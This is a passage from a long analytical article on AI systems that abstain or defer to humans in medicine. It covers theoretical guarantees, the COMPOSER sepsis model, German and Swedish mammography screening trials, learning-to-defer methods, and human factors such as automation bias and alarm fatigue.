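ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and d measures how complicated the possible rules are. No comparable limit exists for abstentions on Q, because if the new cases are all unlike the old ones, the system may have to abstain on all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove instead that

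abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + size of the shift

where the size of the shift is the smallest share of cases that one would have to replace to turn P into Q.

For a rare event, the guarantee on errors is too weak to help. With d = 10, δ = 5%, and 100,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled cases, 2ε is about 20%. A program that never raised an alarm would be wrong in only 0.1% of the hospital's cases. Lowering 2ε to 0.1% would take about 7.5 billion labelled cases and as many unlabelled ones.

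The formula also assumes that some rule in the class makes no errors. If the best rule misclassifies a fraction η of cases, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee both rates below √(η/8). When η is 0.1%, that limit is 1.1%, or 11 times the hospital's base rate.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, May 2026) extends the framework to a system that makes a series of decisions by imitating an expert. The system stops as soon as one of a small set of rival rules, all consistent with the training data, would act differently. Applying Rejectron to each step separately would require data that grows with the square of the number of steps. A decision every 15 minutes means 96 steps a day, which gives a factor of 9,216. Goel and colleagues remove this factor when errors have serious consequences at only a few steps.

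### Why detecting unfamiliar cases can still be impossible

Other theorems seem to contradict these guarantees. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data in general. Detection is not learnable when familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap or, in some settings, even when they are separate. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds a "no free lunch" theorem, but also gives algorithms for the situations where detection is learnable.

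Both sets of results hold because a detector has to work out which population a case came from, while PQ learning only has to avoid wrong answers. Suppose a classifier trained on adults receives a child's readings that an adult could also have had. Detection fails because nothing in the readings shows that the patient is a child. But if the readings carry the same risk in children and adults, the classifier's answer is still right and it doesn't need to abstain. If no adult has such readings, rules that fit all the adults may disagree about them, and Rejectron then abstains. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) makes the same point about systems that incur a fixed penalty for each abstention, which can abstain selectively without knowing which cases are new.

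PQ learning also uses a batch of unlabelled cases from the new population, which the detectors in the impossibility theorems lack. A lung scan from a patient with a new disease may look normal by itself, but hundreds of similar scans in one week are suspicious. The batch helps less with rare events, because a single missile launch of an unfamiliar type forms no cluster. If 20 of 100,000 patients have an unfamiliar form of sepsis, they make up 0.02% of the batch, far below any ε the hospital could achieve.

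### When familiar readings acquire a new meaning

PQ learning's guarantee holds only if the correct answer for a given input never changes. Suppose a new infection produces the same early readings as a normal recovery from surgery. If a hospital has 5,000 patients with these readings and their risk of sepsis rises from 0.05% to 1%, the expected number of septic patients rises from 2.5 to 50. The classifier still gives them all a score of 0.05% and answers "no alarm".

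No novelty test can detect this change. Novelty tests, scores and abstention rules are all calculated from the inputs, so if the inputs are as common as before, the results are too. Only outcomes can reveal the change, and hospitals may not check outcomes for patients without an alarm. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the missed events, the hospital would have to examine about 300 of these 5,000 patients. If it didn't know which group to examine and sampled from everyone the classifier had cleared, it would have to examine about 4,800.

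A new measurement that separates the two groups, such as a test for the virus, would make the change visible in the inputs. Until one is added, raising or lowering the thresholds cannot separate the groups either.

### The abstention rate as a signal for retraining

An operator can watch the abstention rate without waiting for outcomes. If the rule stays fixed and its abstention rate rises from 5% to 16%, the inequality above implies that at least 11% of the cases have changed. The same is true of any fixed rule, including one for alerts. In the COVID-19 data, the share of patients with an alert rose by 11 percentage points, so the mix of readings must have changed by at least that much, whether or not the alerts were right.

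But a change in the inputs is different from a rise in errors, as an experiment by Goldwasser and colleagues shows. They trained SelectiveNet on lower-case handwritten letters, and in ordinary conditions it abstained on 21% of them. When they mixed in capital letters, it abstained on 46% and made errors on only 0.8%. They then tried a test set with thousands of near-copies of a few letters that another classifier had misclassified. SelectiveNet abstained on only 24%, and its error rate reached 77%. An operator who watched only the abstention rate would have investigated the capital letters and missed the errors on the near-copies.

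*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to test specifically for harmful changes. It measures how much classifiers that agree on the training data can disagree about new cases. Unusually strong disagreement means the training data no longer determine the answers. This test, too, cannot detect a change in what the inputs mean if the inputs themselves stay the same.

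A change in the base rate of a rare event also barely affects the abstention rate. If sepsis became three times as common at the hospital, abstentions would rise from 5,000 to about 5,050 in 100,000 cases, which is within the usual random variation. But faultless reviewers would find 90 sepsis cases among those abstentions instead of 30. The hospital should therefore track how many referrals the reviewers confirm as well as how many they receive.

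The abstention rate also becomes useless as a signal of changing conditions if the system keeps adjusting its threshold to refer a fixed share of cases, such as 5%. The rate then stays the same even when cases become harder, and the system answers some that it would previously have referred. A hospital with a fixed number of reviewers can still record how many cases the system would have referred at the original threshold.

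Once the hospital has found a harmful change, it needs labelled events from the new conditions to retrain the classifier. At a base rate of 0.1%, collecting even 30 of them takes about 30,000 patients, and a pandemic can change the mix of patients again before then.

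## What have deployed systems that abstain achieved?

Most results so far come from stored data, but a few systems that abstain have been used in patient care. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, went live in two emergency departments in December 2022. Each hour it either gives a patient a sepsis score or labels them "indeterminate". Breast-screening programmes in Germany and Sweden have tried software that divides cases between machine and radiologist in other ways.

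### How COMPOSER rejects a patient

COMPOSER has three modules, which Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe in detail. The first allows for old data. It multiplies each vital sign or laboratory result by

f = 2 × [1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α²δ / 24))]

where δ is the age of the result in hours and α is a number the model learns for each type of measurement. If α is 1, a fresh result keeps its full value, a day-old result keeps 54% of it and a three-day-old result 9%. The average patient has a value of zero on this scale, so old results fade towards the average. Staff measure sicker patients more often, but how often also depends on the hospital's habits. The formula lets the network use the age of a result without relying on how often staff measure. A small network then compresses everything into 40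 numbers.

The second module uses a form of conformal prediction to decide whether to abstain. It stores two "conformal sets" of past examples, one septic and one non-septic. For each set, it measures how similar the new case is to the members and calculates the share of members at least as unusual as the new case. If that share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate". Otherwise the case goes to the third module, a network that calculates the score.

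COMPOSER accepts a case that resembles either of the two sets, so its developers could adjust each set separately. They varied how much missing data and how large a prediction error they would tolerate in each, and kept the combination that worked best on a measure that favours sensitivity. A set that tolerates more missing data lets more cases through. In intensive care, COMPOSER rejected 12.4–13.9% of the hours counted as septic and 24.6–27.8% of the others. In emergency departments, it rejected 6.5–9.9% of septic hours and 13.6–16.1% of the others.

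COMPOSER's developers chose the cases in its septic set for their data quality and low error, so the usual conformal guarantee does not hold. If the set were a random sample of septic cases, COMPOSER would reject only about 5% of new septic cases. Because of the selection, it rejected more than twice that share in intensive care. The "indeterminate" label therefore covers patients with sparse data and patients like those the network got wrong, as well as unfamiliar ones.

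Most methods in the 2024 benchmark abstained disproportionately on events, with minority coefficients below 0.5. COMPOSER's coefficient in intensive care is about 1.2, meaning it abstains less often on septic hours than on others. This is suitable when nobody examines the abstentions, but it makes them a poor list for reviewers. About 3% of the intensive-care hours in the developers' test at Emory University Hospital were septic. At the rejection rates above, only about 1.5% of the hours the model labelled indeterminate would be septic.

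### The test at another hospital

The developers trained COMPOSER on San Diego patients, tested it on stored records from Emory, and compared it with a plain neural network that used the same number of inputs. The table below shows the results for intensive care. Its last row is calculated from the base rate, sensitivity and specificity.

| | Plain network | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.910 | 0.925 |
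| Specificity | 67.0% | 90.7% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.296 | 0.043 |
| Positive predictive value, as published | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| Positive predictive value, calculated | 7% | 21% |

At these rates, a 20-bed unit would get 142 false alarms a day from the plain network and 21 from COMPOSER. An 85% reduction in false alarms should have raised the positive predictive value far more, but it rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%.

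The plain network's published figures cannot all be right. If it raised 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour and 23% of its alarms were real, it would have raised true alarms in 8.8% of all patient-hours, but only 3.0% were septic. With a specificity of 67.0% and a sensitivity of 80%, its positive predictive value would be 7%, and even with perfect sensitivity it would be only 8.6%. If the published positive predictive value of 23.0% is correct, the specificity must have been about 92%, and COMPOSER hardly reduced false alarms. COMPOSER's own figures are also inconsistent for Emory's emergency departments, where the published positive predictive value was 13.4% and the calculated one is 27%.

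The two models' false-alarm rates may also have been counted differently. The developers' test policy silenced the model for six hours after each alarm, which limits a long-stay patient to about 0.17 alarms an hour. The plain network's rate of 0.296 exceeds that limit, while COMPOSER's 0.043 is less than half of what its specificity implies without silencing. Based on specificity alone, COMPOSER reduced false alarms by 72%, compared with the 85% calculated from these rates.

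Part of that reduction may come from the threshold, which the developers set at San Diego to give 80% sensitivity and used unchanged at Emory. If scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.910 corresponds to a specificity of about 85% at that sensitivity. The plain network's specificity was only 67.0%, which suggests that the threshold was too low for Emory's patients. A new threshold might have removed more than half of the network's false alarms without abstention.

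The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstention either, because the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's treatment of old data. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the "indeterminate" label, but they did not report results for COMPOSER with the second module switched off. The plain network raised false alarms in 33% of non-septic hours and COMPOSER in 9.3%, a difference of 24 percentage points. COMPOSER abstained on about 26% of non-septic hours, so abstention could explain the whole difference if nearly every abstention replaced a false alarm. If COMPOSER had abstained at random, abstention would explain only about nine points.

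### What should a nurse do with "indeterminate"?

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not readily obvious" how clinicians should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low score. In Physician's Weekly, Gabriel Wardi, one of the developers, compared the indeterminate label to a doctor being unsure and waiting for more data. Unlike a doctor, however, COMPOSER cannot order a blood test and depends on whatever data the staff enter next.

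COMPOSER tries again every hour, which reduces the risk of abstaining. In the typical test group, it rejected every septic hour for only 1.1% of septic patients and raised at least one alarm during the septic hours of more than 90%. The second figure counts a patient as caught after a single alarm, however late it came, and neither figure shows how much time was lost while patients were indeterminate.

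The "indeterminate" label could still be useful at the bedside. When few results are available, a model may give a seriously ill patient a low score, and showing "indeterminate" instead avoids the false reassurance that score could give staff. The developers suggest dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and amount of missing data, and attaching an instruction to each group, such as ordering more laboratory tests. They also propose using the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate cases to decide when to retrain the model, although harmful changes don't always affect that rate.

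### Deaths before and after

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied what happened when the two San Diego emergency departments began to use COMPOSER. An alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's record, and the nurse decided whether to call a doctor. The departments sent alerts to nurses because nurses open records often, while a doctor there may have 15 to 20 patients at once. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" in more than half of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without responding.

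The study covered 5,065 septic patients in the 705 days before the launch and 1,152 in the 145 days after it. The share who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. A statistical model that allowed for season, trends and the mix of patients predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. The headline result, a 17% relative reduction in mortality, is measured against this prediction and amounts to 22 lives over five months. Wardi put the benefit at about 60 lives a year, according to Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024).

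More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on a rise in mortality that the model predicted but nobody observed. The observed fall of 0.8 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about one point. The patients' age, other illnesses and organ function were similar before and after the launch, so the predicted rise presumably reflects season or trend more than sicker patients. The actual mortality rate was just below the predicted range of 9.8% to 13.0%.

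The number of alerts also makes the estimate look high. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, later found that about a quarter of COMPOSER's alarms in the same departments were for septic patients. At that rate, the roughly 1,120 alerts in the study period would have reached at most 280 of the 1,152 septic patients. If 11.4% of those 280 would otherwise have died, the alerts would have had to prevent 22 of 32 deaths. This is hard to believe unless the patients with alerts were much sicker than average or the project also improved the care of other patients. Boussina and colleagues think the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general.

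Some findings are consistent with a real benefit. More patients than predicted received the full set of recommended sepsis care (53.4% versus 48.4%), and patients' organ function deteriorated slightly less than predicted. Antibiotics also came sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor. For an 80-year-old man with typical readings, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was then 7.7 hours, compared with 14.5 hours when the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses are more likely to call a doctor about patients who are obviously infected, and doctors would treat those patients sooner anyway.

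Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Both departments started using the software, so the study had no comparison group from the same months. Boussina and colleagues also didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Because abstention was part of COMPOSER throughout, the study cannot show whether a version that always answered would have done as well.

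### A language model for the uncertain scores

The 2025 version, COMPOSER-LLM, adds a language model that reads the patient's notes when the score is between 0.5 and 0.75. Scores of 0.75 or more raise an alarm directly, and scores below 0.5 raise none. COMPOSER alone used a single threshold of 0.6. The second module still rejects unfamiliar cases as indeterminate, so they don't reach the language model.

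The language model, an open model called Mixtral 8x7B, looks for signs and symptoms such as fever, low blood pressure or a positive flu test. It checks for each sign three times, and the system uses the majority answer. A separate calculator then applies Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of severe sepsis and of 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and pancreatitis. The system raises an alarm if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

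Shashikumar and colleagues compared several versions on past patients from the same emergency departments.

| Version | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| Language model asked directly about sepsis | 34.4% | 35.1% | not given |
| Symptoms used to estimate sepsis only | 72.1% | 31.9% | 0.021 |
| Symptoms used to rank all 19 conditions | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |

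The language model missed most of the septic patients when asked for a verdict, but using it to collect facts for the calculator left sensitivity almost unchanged. In a test on 754 new patients in May and June 2024, the full system had a sensitivity of 70.8% and a positive predictive value of 58.2%. COMPOSER alone had the same sensitivity but a positive predictive value of 25.1%.

The scoring rule favoured the full system, however. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alert for any other patient counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. If it ranked third, for example, a patient without sepsis could set off an alert that was not counted as false. The published rates for the 2024 test imply about 98 correct alarms and 71 false ones. If the rule left out another 71 false alarms, the positive predictive value would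 be 41%, still well above that of COMPOSER alone. The rule may also explain part of the gap between the last two rows of the table.

The test included only patients who had scored above 0.5 at least once. It left out septic patients who never did, so the sensitivity among all septic patients must be lower than 70.8%. The system also had to wait for someone to write notes, which could delay alarms for patients in the review band.

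Many of the false alarms may have been worth raising. Two doctors on the research team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. But nurses never saw the alerts during the 2024 test, so it could not show whether patients benefited. It does show that the review band can run with few calls to the language model, about ten a day.

### German radiologists and the scans without a tag

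Breast cancer among women screened is rarer than sepsis in these departments, at about six cases per 1,000 women. In Germany, two radiologists read every scan independently, and if either sees something suspicious, a group of radiologists decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The PRAIM study added software called Vara MG to this process at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women.

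The software tagged 56.7% of scans as normal and marked 1.5% as highly suspicious, using a separate model for each task. It gave no prediction for the remaining 42%. Radiologists read every scan, so abstention meant only that they received no advice from the software. To limit over-reliance, the software warned about a suspicious scan only after a radiologist had judged it unsuspicious. It then showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

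Of the 260,739 women in the AI group, 2,233 had scans that set off such a warning. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of these, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

The normal tag was less important for finding cancer, but the results for scans with this tag show how much reading time and how many callbacks could be avoided if radiologists skipped them. Among the 154,891 such scans in the AI group, radiologists still called back 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Two radiologists read each scan, spending an average of 39 seconds each, so each cancer found took about 170 hours of reading and 95 callbacks. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these scans, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than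 the control group's, with 15% fewer women called back. That calculation accounts for missing those 20 cancers but not for any that both the software and the radiologists missed, which would emerge only with longer follow-up.

The main difficulty is that radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, and could see the normal tag before choosing. Some read the tagged scans with the software and then switched to their usual program for the rest. Because a scan counted as part of the AI group if at least one reader used the software, this switching gave that group more of the easy scans. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and instead gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without the software, given the normal tag and the radiologists involved.

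| | AI group, unadjusted | Control group, unadjusted | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of those called back who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjusted detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment reversed the result for the other two measures. Easy scans should have lowered the AI group's call-back rate, but its unadjusted rate was higher. Radiologists who call back more women therefore probably used the software more, which makes the adjustment for radiologists very important. Several alternative analyses produced similar results, and a check that should have shown no effect showed a difference of only 0.8%, though with an uncertainty of about 11 points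 either way.

More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have harmed the patient. The adjusted rate of in situ cancer rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the increase in invasive cancer, from 4.8 to 5.2, could have been due to chance.

### One reader or two in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial used software called Transpara to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or higher. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without the software. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows how concentrated the cancers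 were in high-scoring scans among the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

| Score | Scans | Readers | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |
| No score | 306 | standard reading | 0 | – |

Transpara therefore doesn't abstain in the usual sense, because it never clears or calls back a woman by itself. It directs radiologists' time to the women most likely to have cancer, much as the cost rule does when reviewers are scarce. The true abstentions, in the last row, are the scans that the software could not process. These were read as in the control group, so they had a clear and safe default, unlike COMPOSER's indeterminate cases.

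*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the full trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups of almost equal size. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. They called back 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the control group. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group.

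The trial's main outcome was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, since these include the ones that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.18, with its upper end just below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set in advance. The trial therefore shows that halving the readings did not cause many more missed cancers, but not that it reduced them. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the 12% reduction clinically relevant, which is a stronger claim than the interval supports.

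Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the rise came from 76 additional cancers found at screening in the AI group. Only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in that group. That drop would have been much larger if all the additional cancers had been about to cause symptoms, so many of them must have been cancers that would have surfaced at a later screening or never. Finding them early may still save lives, since 53 of the 76 were invasive, but results from later screening rounds are needed to tell how many mattered.

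### Which designs show cause and effect?

MASAI assigned women to groups at random, so it can show that the software changed the results. However, it tested several changes together. The reduction in readings clearly came from sending most scans to one reader, but the additional cancers may have been found because of the marks on the images, the visible scores or the instruction to call back nearly all women in the riskiest 1%. To separate these effects, a trial would need another group in which two radiologists read every scan with the same marks and scores. The results also come from one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists, one make of scanner and one program.

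PRAIM supports a causal claim only if it adjusted for every important reason for using the software. The normal tag and the choice of radiologists were probably the main reasons, but a radiologist might also have switched programs after glancing at a difficult scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a September 2026 review, keeps three prospective trials, including MASAI, separate from other studies and advises against averaging their results because they addressed different questions. One trial, for example, replaced a radiologist with software and found about as many cancers as two radiologists did.

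The evidence on sepsis deaths is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, notes that it comes from nonrandomized studies. One study of a different alert system found 18.7% lower mortality among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. But the review rated that study at serious risk of bias, and staff may respond faster when patients are obviously ill or more nurses are on shift. Boussina and colleagues avoided this problem by counting all septic patients, however nurses responded to the alerts. Their result still depends on the prediction of what would have happened without COMPOSER.

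A randomized trial could settle the question, but it would need about 4,100 septic patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%. The two San Diego departments see about 2,900 septic patients a year, so enrolling both groups would take almost three years. The trial would take longer still if it assigned whole shifts or departments instead of individual patients, to stop nurses from applying what they learn from the alerts to everyone.

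Measuring how abstention affects COMPOSER's false alarms would be much easier. The hospital could run the model silently on the same patients with and without its second module, adjust the thresholds so both versions catch equally many septic patients, and compare their false alarms. Finding out whether the word "indeterminate" changes what nurses do would require showing it to some nurses and not others.

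## How well do people judge the cases they are given?

Referring a case helps only if the person who receives it handles it better than the classifier would. A review band does not account for this because it uses only the classifier's score. Learning-to-defer methods train a system to compare the person with the classifier. The system refers a case when the person is more likely to be right, even if the classifier's confidence is fairly high. It keeps a difficult case if the person is even less likely than the classifier to get it right.

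### Comparing the person with the classifier

Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, set out the loss. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer to case x, h(x) the person's answer and y the truth, with g(x) equal to 1 if the classifier answers and 0 if it refers. Training minimizes the average of

g(x) · l_M(f(x), y) + (1 − g(x)) · l_H(h(x), y)

where l_M is the loss from the machine's answer and l_H the loss from the person's. The second can include a charge for the person's time even when the answer is right. The system should therefore refer a case whenever the person's expected loss is the lower of the two.

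Suppose the hospital's reviewer has time for only one of two patients. Patient A is sedated after an operation, so the reviewer can learn little at the bedside. Patient B is awake and can describe symptoms that aren't among the classifier's inputs. As before, a miss costs 1,000, a false alarm 20 and a review 1.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of sepsis | 2% | 1% |
| Expected cost of the classifier's better answer | 19.6 (alarm) | 10 (no alarm) |
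| Share of such events the reviewer misses | 50% | 5% |
| Share of such non-events the reviewer wrongly confirms | 10% | 1% |
| Expected cost of a referral | 13.0 | 1.7 |
| Saving from a referral | 6.6 | 8.3 |

The classifier is less certain about patient A, for whom its two possible answers have almost the same loss. A rule based only on the classifier would refer A, whereas a learning-to-defer method would refer B.

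The classifier can also adapt to the reviewer. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a proof that a model trained to do well on every case may work poorly with a reviewer, since the reviewer will handle some of those cases anyway. Minimizing the loss directly is difficult, so researchers usually train the classifier and the selector together on a substitute loss that is easier to minimize.

All this requires records of both what people decided and what was true, which usually exist for only a small sample of cases. For a rare event, the sample is smaller still. If reviewers have judged 30 septic patients and missed six, their miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%. To distinguish patients like A from patients like B, the hospital would have to split those 30 into even smaller groups. It would also need new records whenever the reviewers changed.

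A system can also learn to send the person almost no cases. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, study settings where one expert is the best choice for most inputs. Existing methods may then send nearly everything to that expert, including the few cases that specialists would handle better. To prevent this, they train the selector with a separate safety margin for each expert. They tested the method on image classifiers and language models, not on people, but warning systems have the same risk. "No alarm" is the correct answer for 99.4% of the patients in the hospital's review band, so a selector trained on plain accuracy would gain little by choosing the reviewer. It would gain more if its training weighted misses and false alarms by their consequences.

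### CoDoC

The best-known medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues presented in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023). CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic model. It learns from past cases which of the model's scores were those where clinicians were more accurate than the model, and it refers new cases with those scores to clinicians.

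In data from a British breast-screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure of two readers and an arbitrator, with the same rate of missed cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. It also improved on both clinicians alone and the model alone in tuberculosis screening.

Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical. The researchers combined clinicians' stored decisions with stored predictions, which assumes that clinicians would have judged the cases the same way if those cases had been referred to them. Experiments on how people search, take advice and respond to abstention give reasons to doubt this assumption.

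### When the thing to find is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Experts, too, can miss more cases when those cases are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a study in which an American hospital slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into its radiologists' ordinary work over nine months. Cancers made up about 1% of the cases they read in that period. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, in which half the women had cancer.

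| | Ordinary work, about 1% cancer | Test session, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the test session found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, so those seven were visible. Evans and colleagues think that people who expect few targets stop searching sooner and are less willing to call an ambiguous shape a target. The radiologists also knew that the test session was an experiment, and this might have changed how they read. Evans and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because radiologists should be at least as careful with apparently real patients.

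Events are just as rare in the hospital's review band, with 30 among 5,000 referrals (0.6%). If its reviewers behaved like the radiologists, they would miss nine of the 30 in routine work. But a test with equal numbers of septic and healthy patients would lead the hospital to expect only three or four misses.

People are also more likely to miss the kinds of target that rarely appear. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who is good at recognizing common forms of sepsis may still overlook an unusual one.

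### When the software is wrong

Reviewers often see the classifier's answer along with the case, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept such an answer despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly, respectively.

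Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course, each diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and their reasoning scored 84.9% on average. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

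In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 experiment, radiology residents chose the correct management for 84.0% of breast-imaging cases when the risk estimates were accurate and 67.3% when they were wrong. Early-stage residents lost the most accuracy.

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a good classifier's would be across all its cases. But a classifier is least reliable on the cases it refers, so reviewers who see its guesses may well encounter errors about as often as in the experiments.

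### When most alarms are false

People can also trust software too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten, while others described clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing the software make mistakes. Frequent false alarms can lead people to respond slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. Even when staff do respond, alerts interrupt them. According to *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, interruptions break up doctors' work, prompt them to work around the system and lead to errors.

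Alarm fatigue can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive classifier. Suppose a lower threshold raises the share of events that set off an alarm from 80% to 90%. If the extra false alarms lead staff to act on only 75% of alarms instead of 90%, the share of events that lead to action falls from 72% to 67.5%.

Referrals carry the same risk. Only one in 167 of the hospital's referrals is an event, so a reviewer who checks 20 a day would see a real event about every eight working days. The University of Michigan's pause in sepsis alerts shows how a hospital may react to such a burden. Nurses in San Diego got few COMPOSER alerts and seldom closed one without responding, but the two sites differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in response to the lower volume alone.

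### What should reviewers be told?

A system that abstains can show the reviewer that it abstained, the answer it would have given, both or neither. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested all four. They asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs on which a model had abstained, 20 under each condition. The model's guess was right for half of them. The right-hand column is calculated from the published averages.

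| Share of correct judgements | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the model abstained | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told that the model abstained | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had abstained helped, perhaps because they looked harder at photographs they expected to be difficult. Showing them the model's guess did harm, raising accuracy by 5.1 points when the guess was right but lowering it by 8.7 when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so there were fewer answers for a correct guess to change.

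These results support telling reviewers about the abstention and hiding the guess. But Bondi and colleagues weighted both types of error equally, and a later experiment with clinicians found that abstentions can increase misses. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none.

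The clinicians judged three cases alone and then six with a model's help. For a random half of the clinicians, the model withheld all its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, displaying "the model defers to you" instead. The other half saw every prediction. The table covers only the conditions for which the model withheld its prediction or would have withheld it.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
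|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
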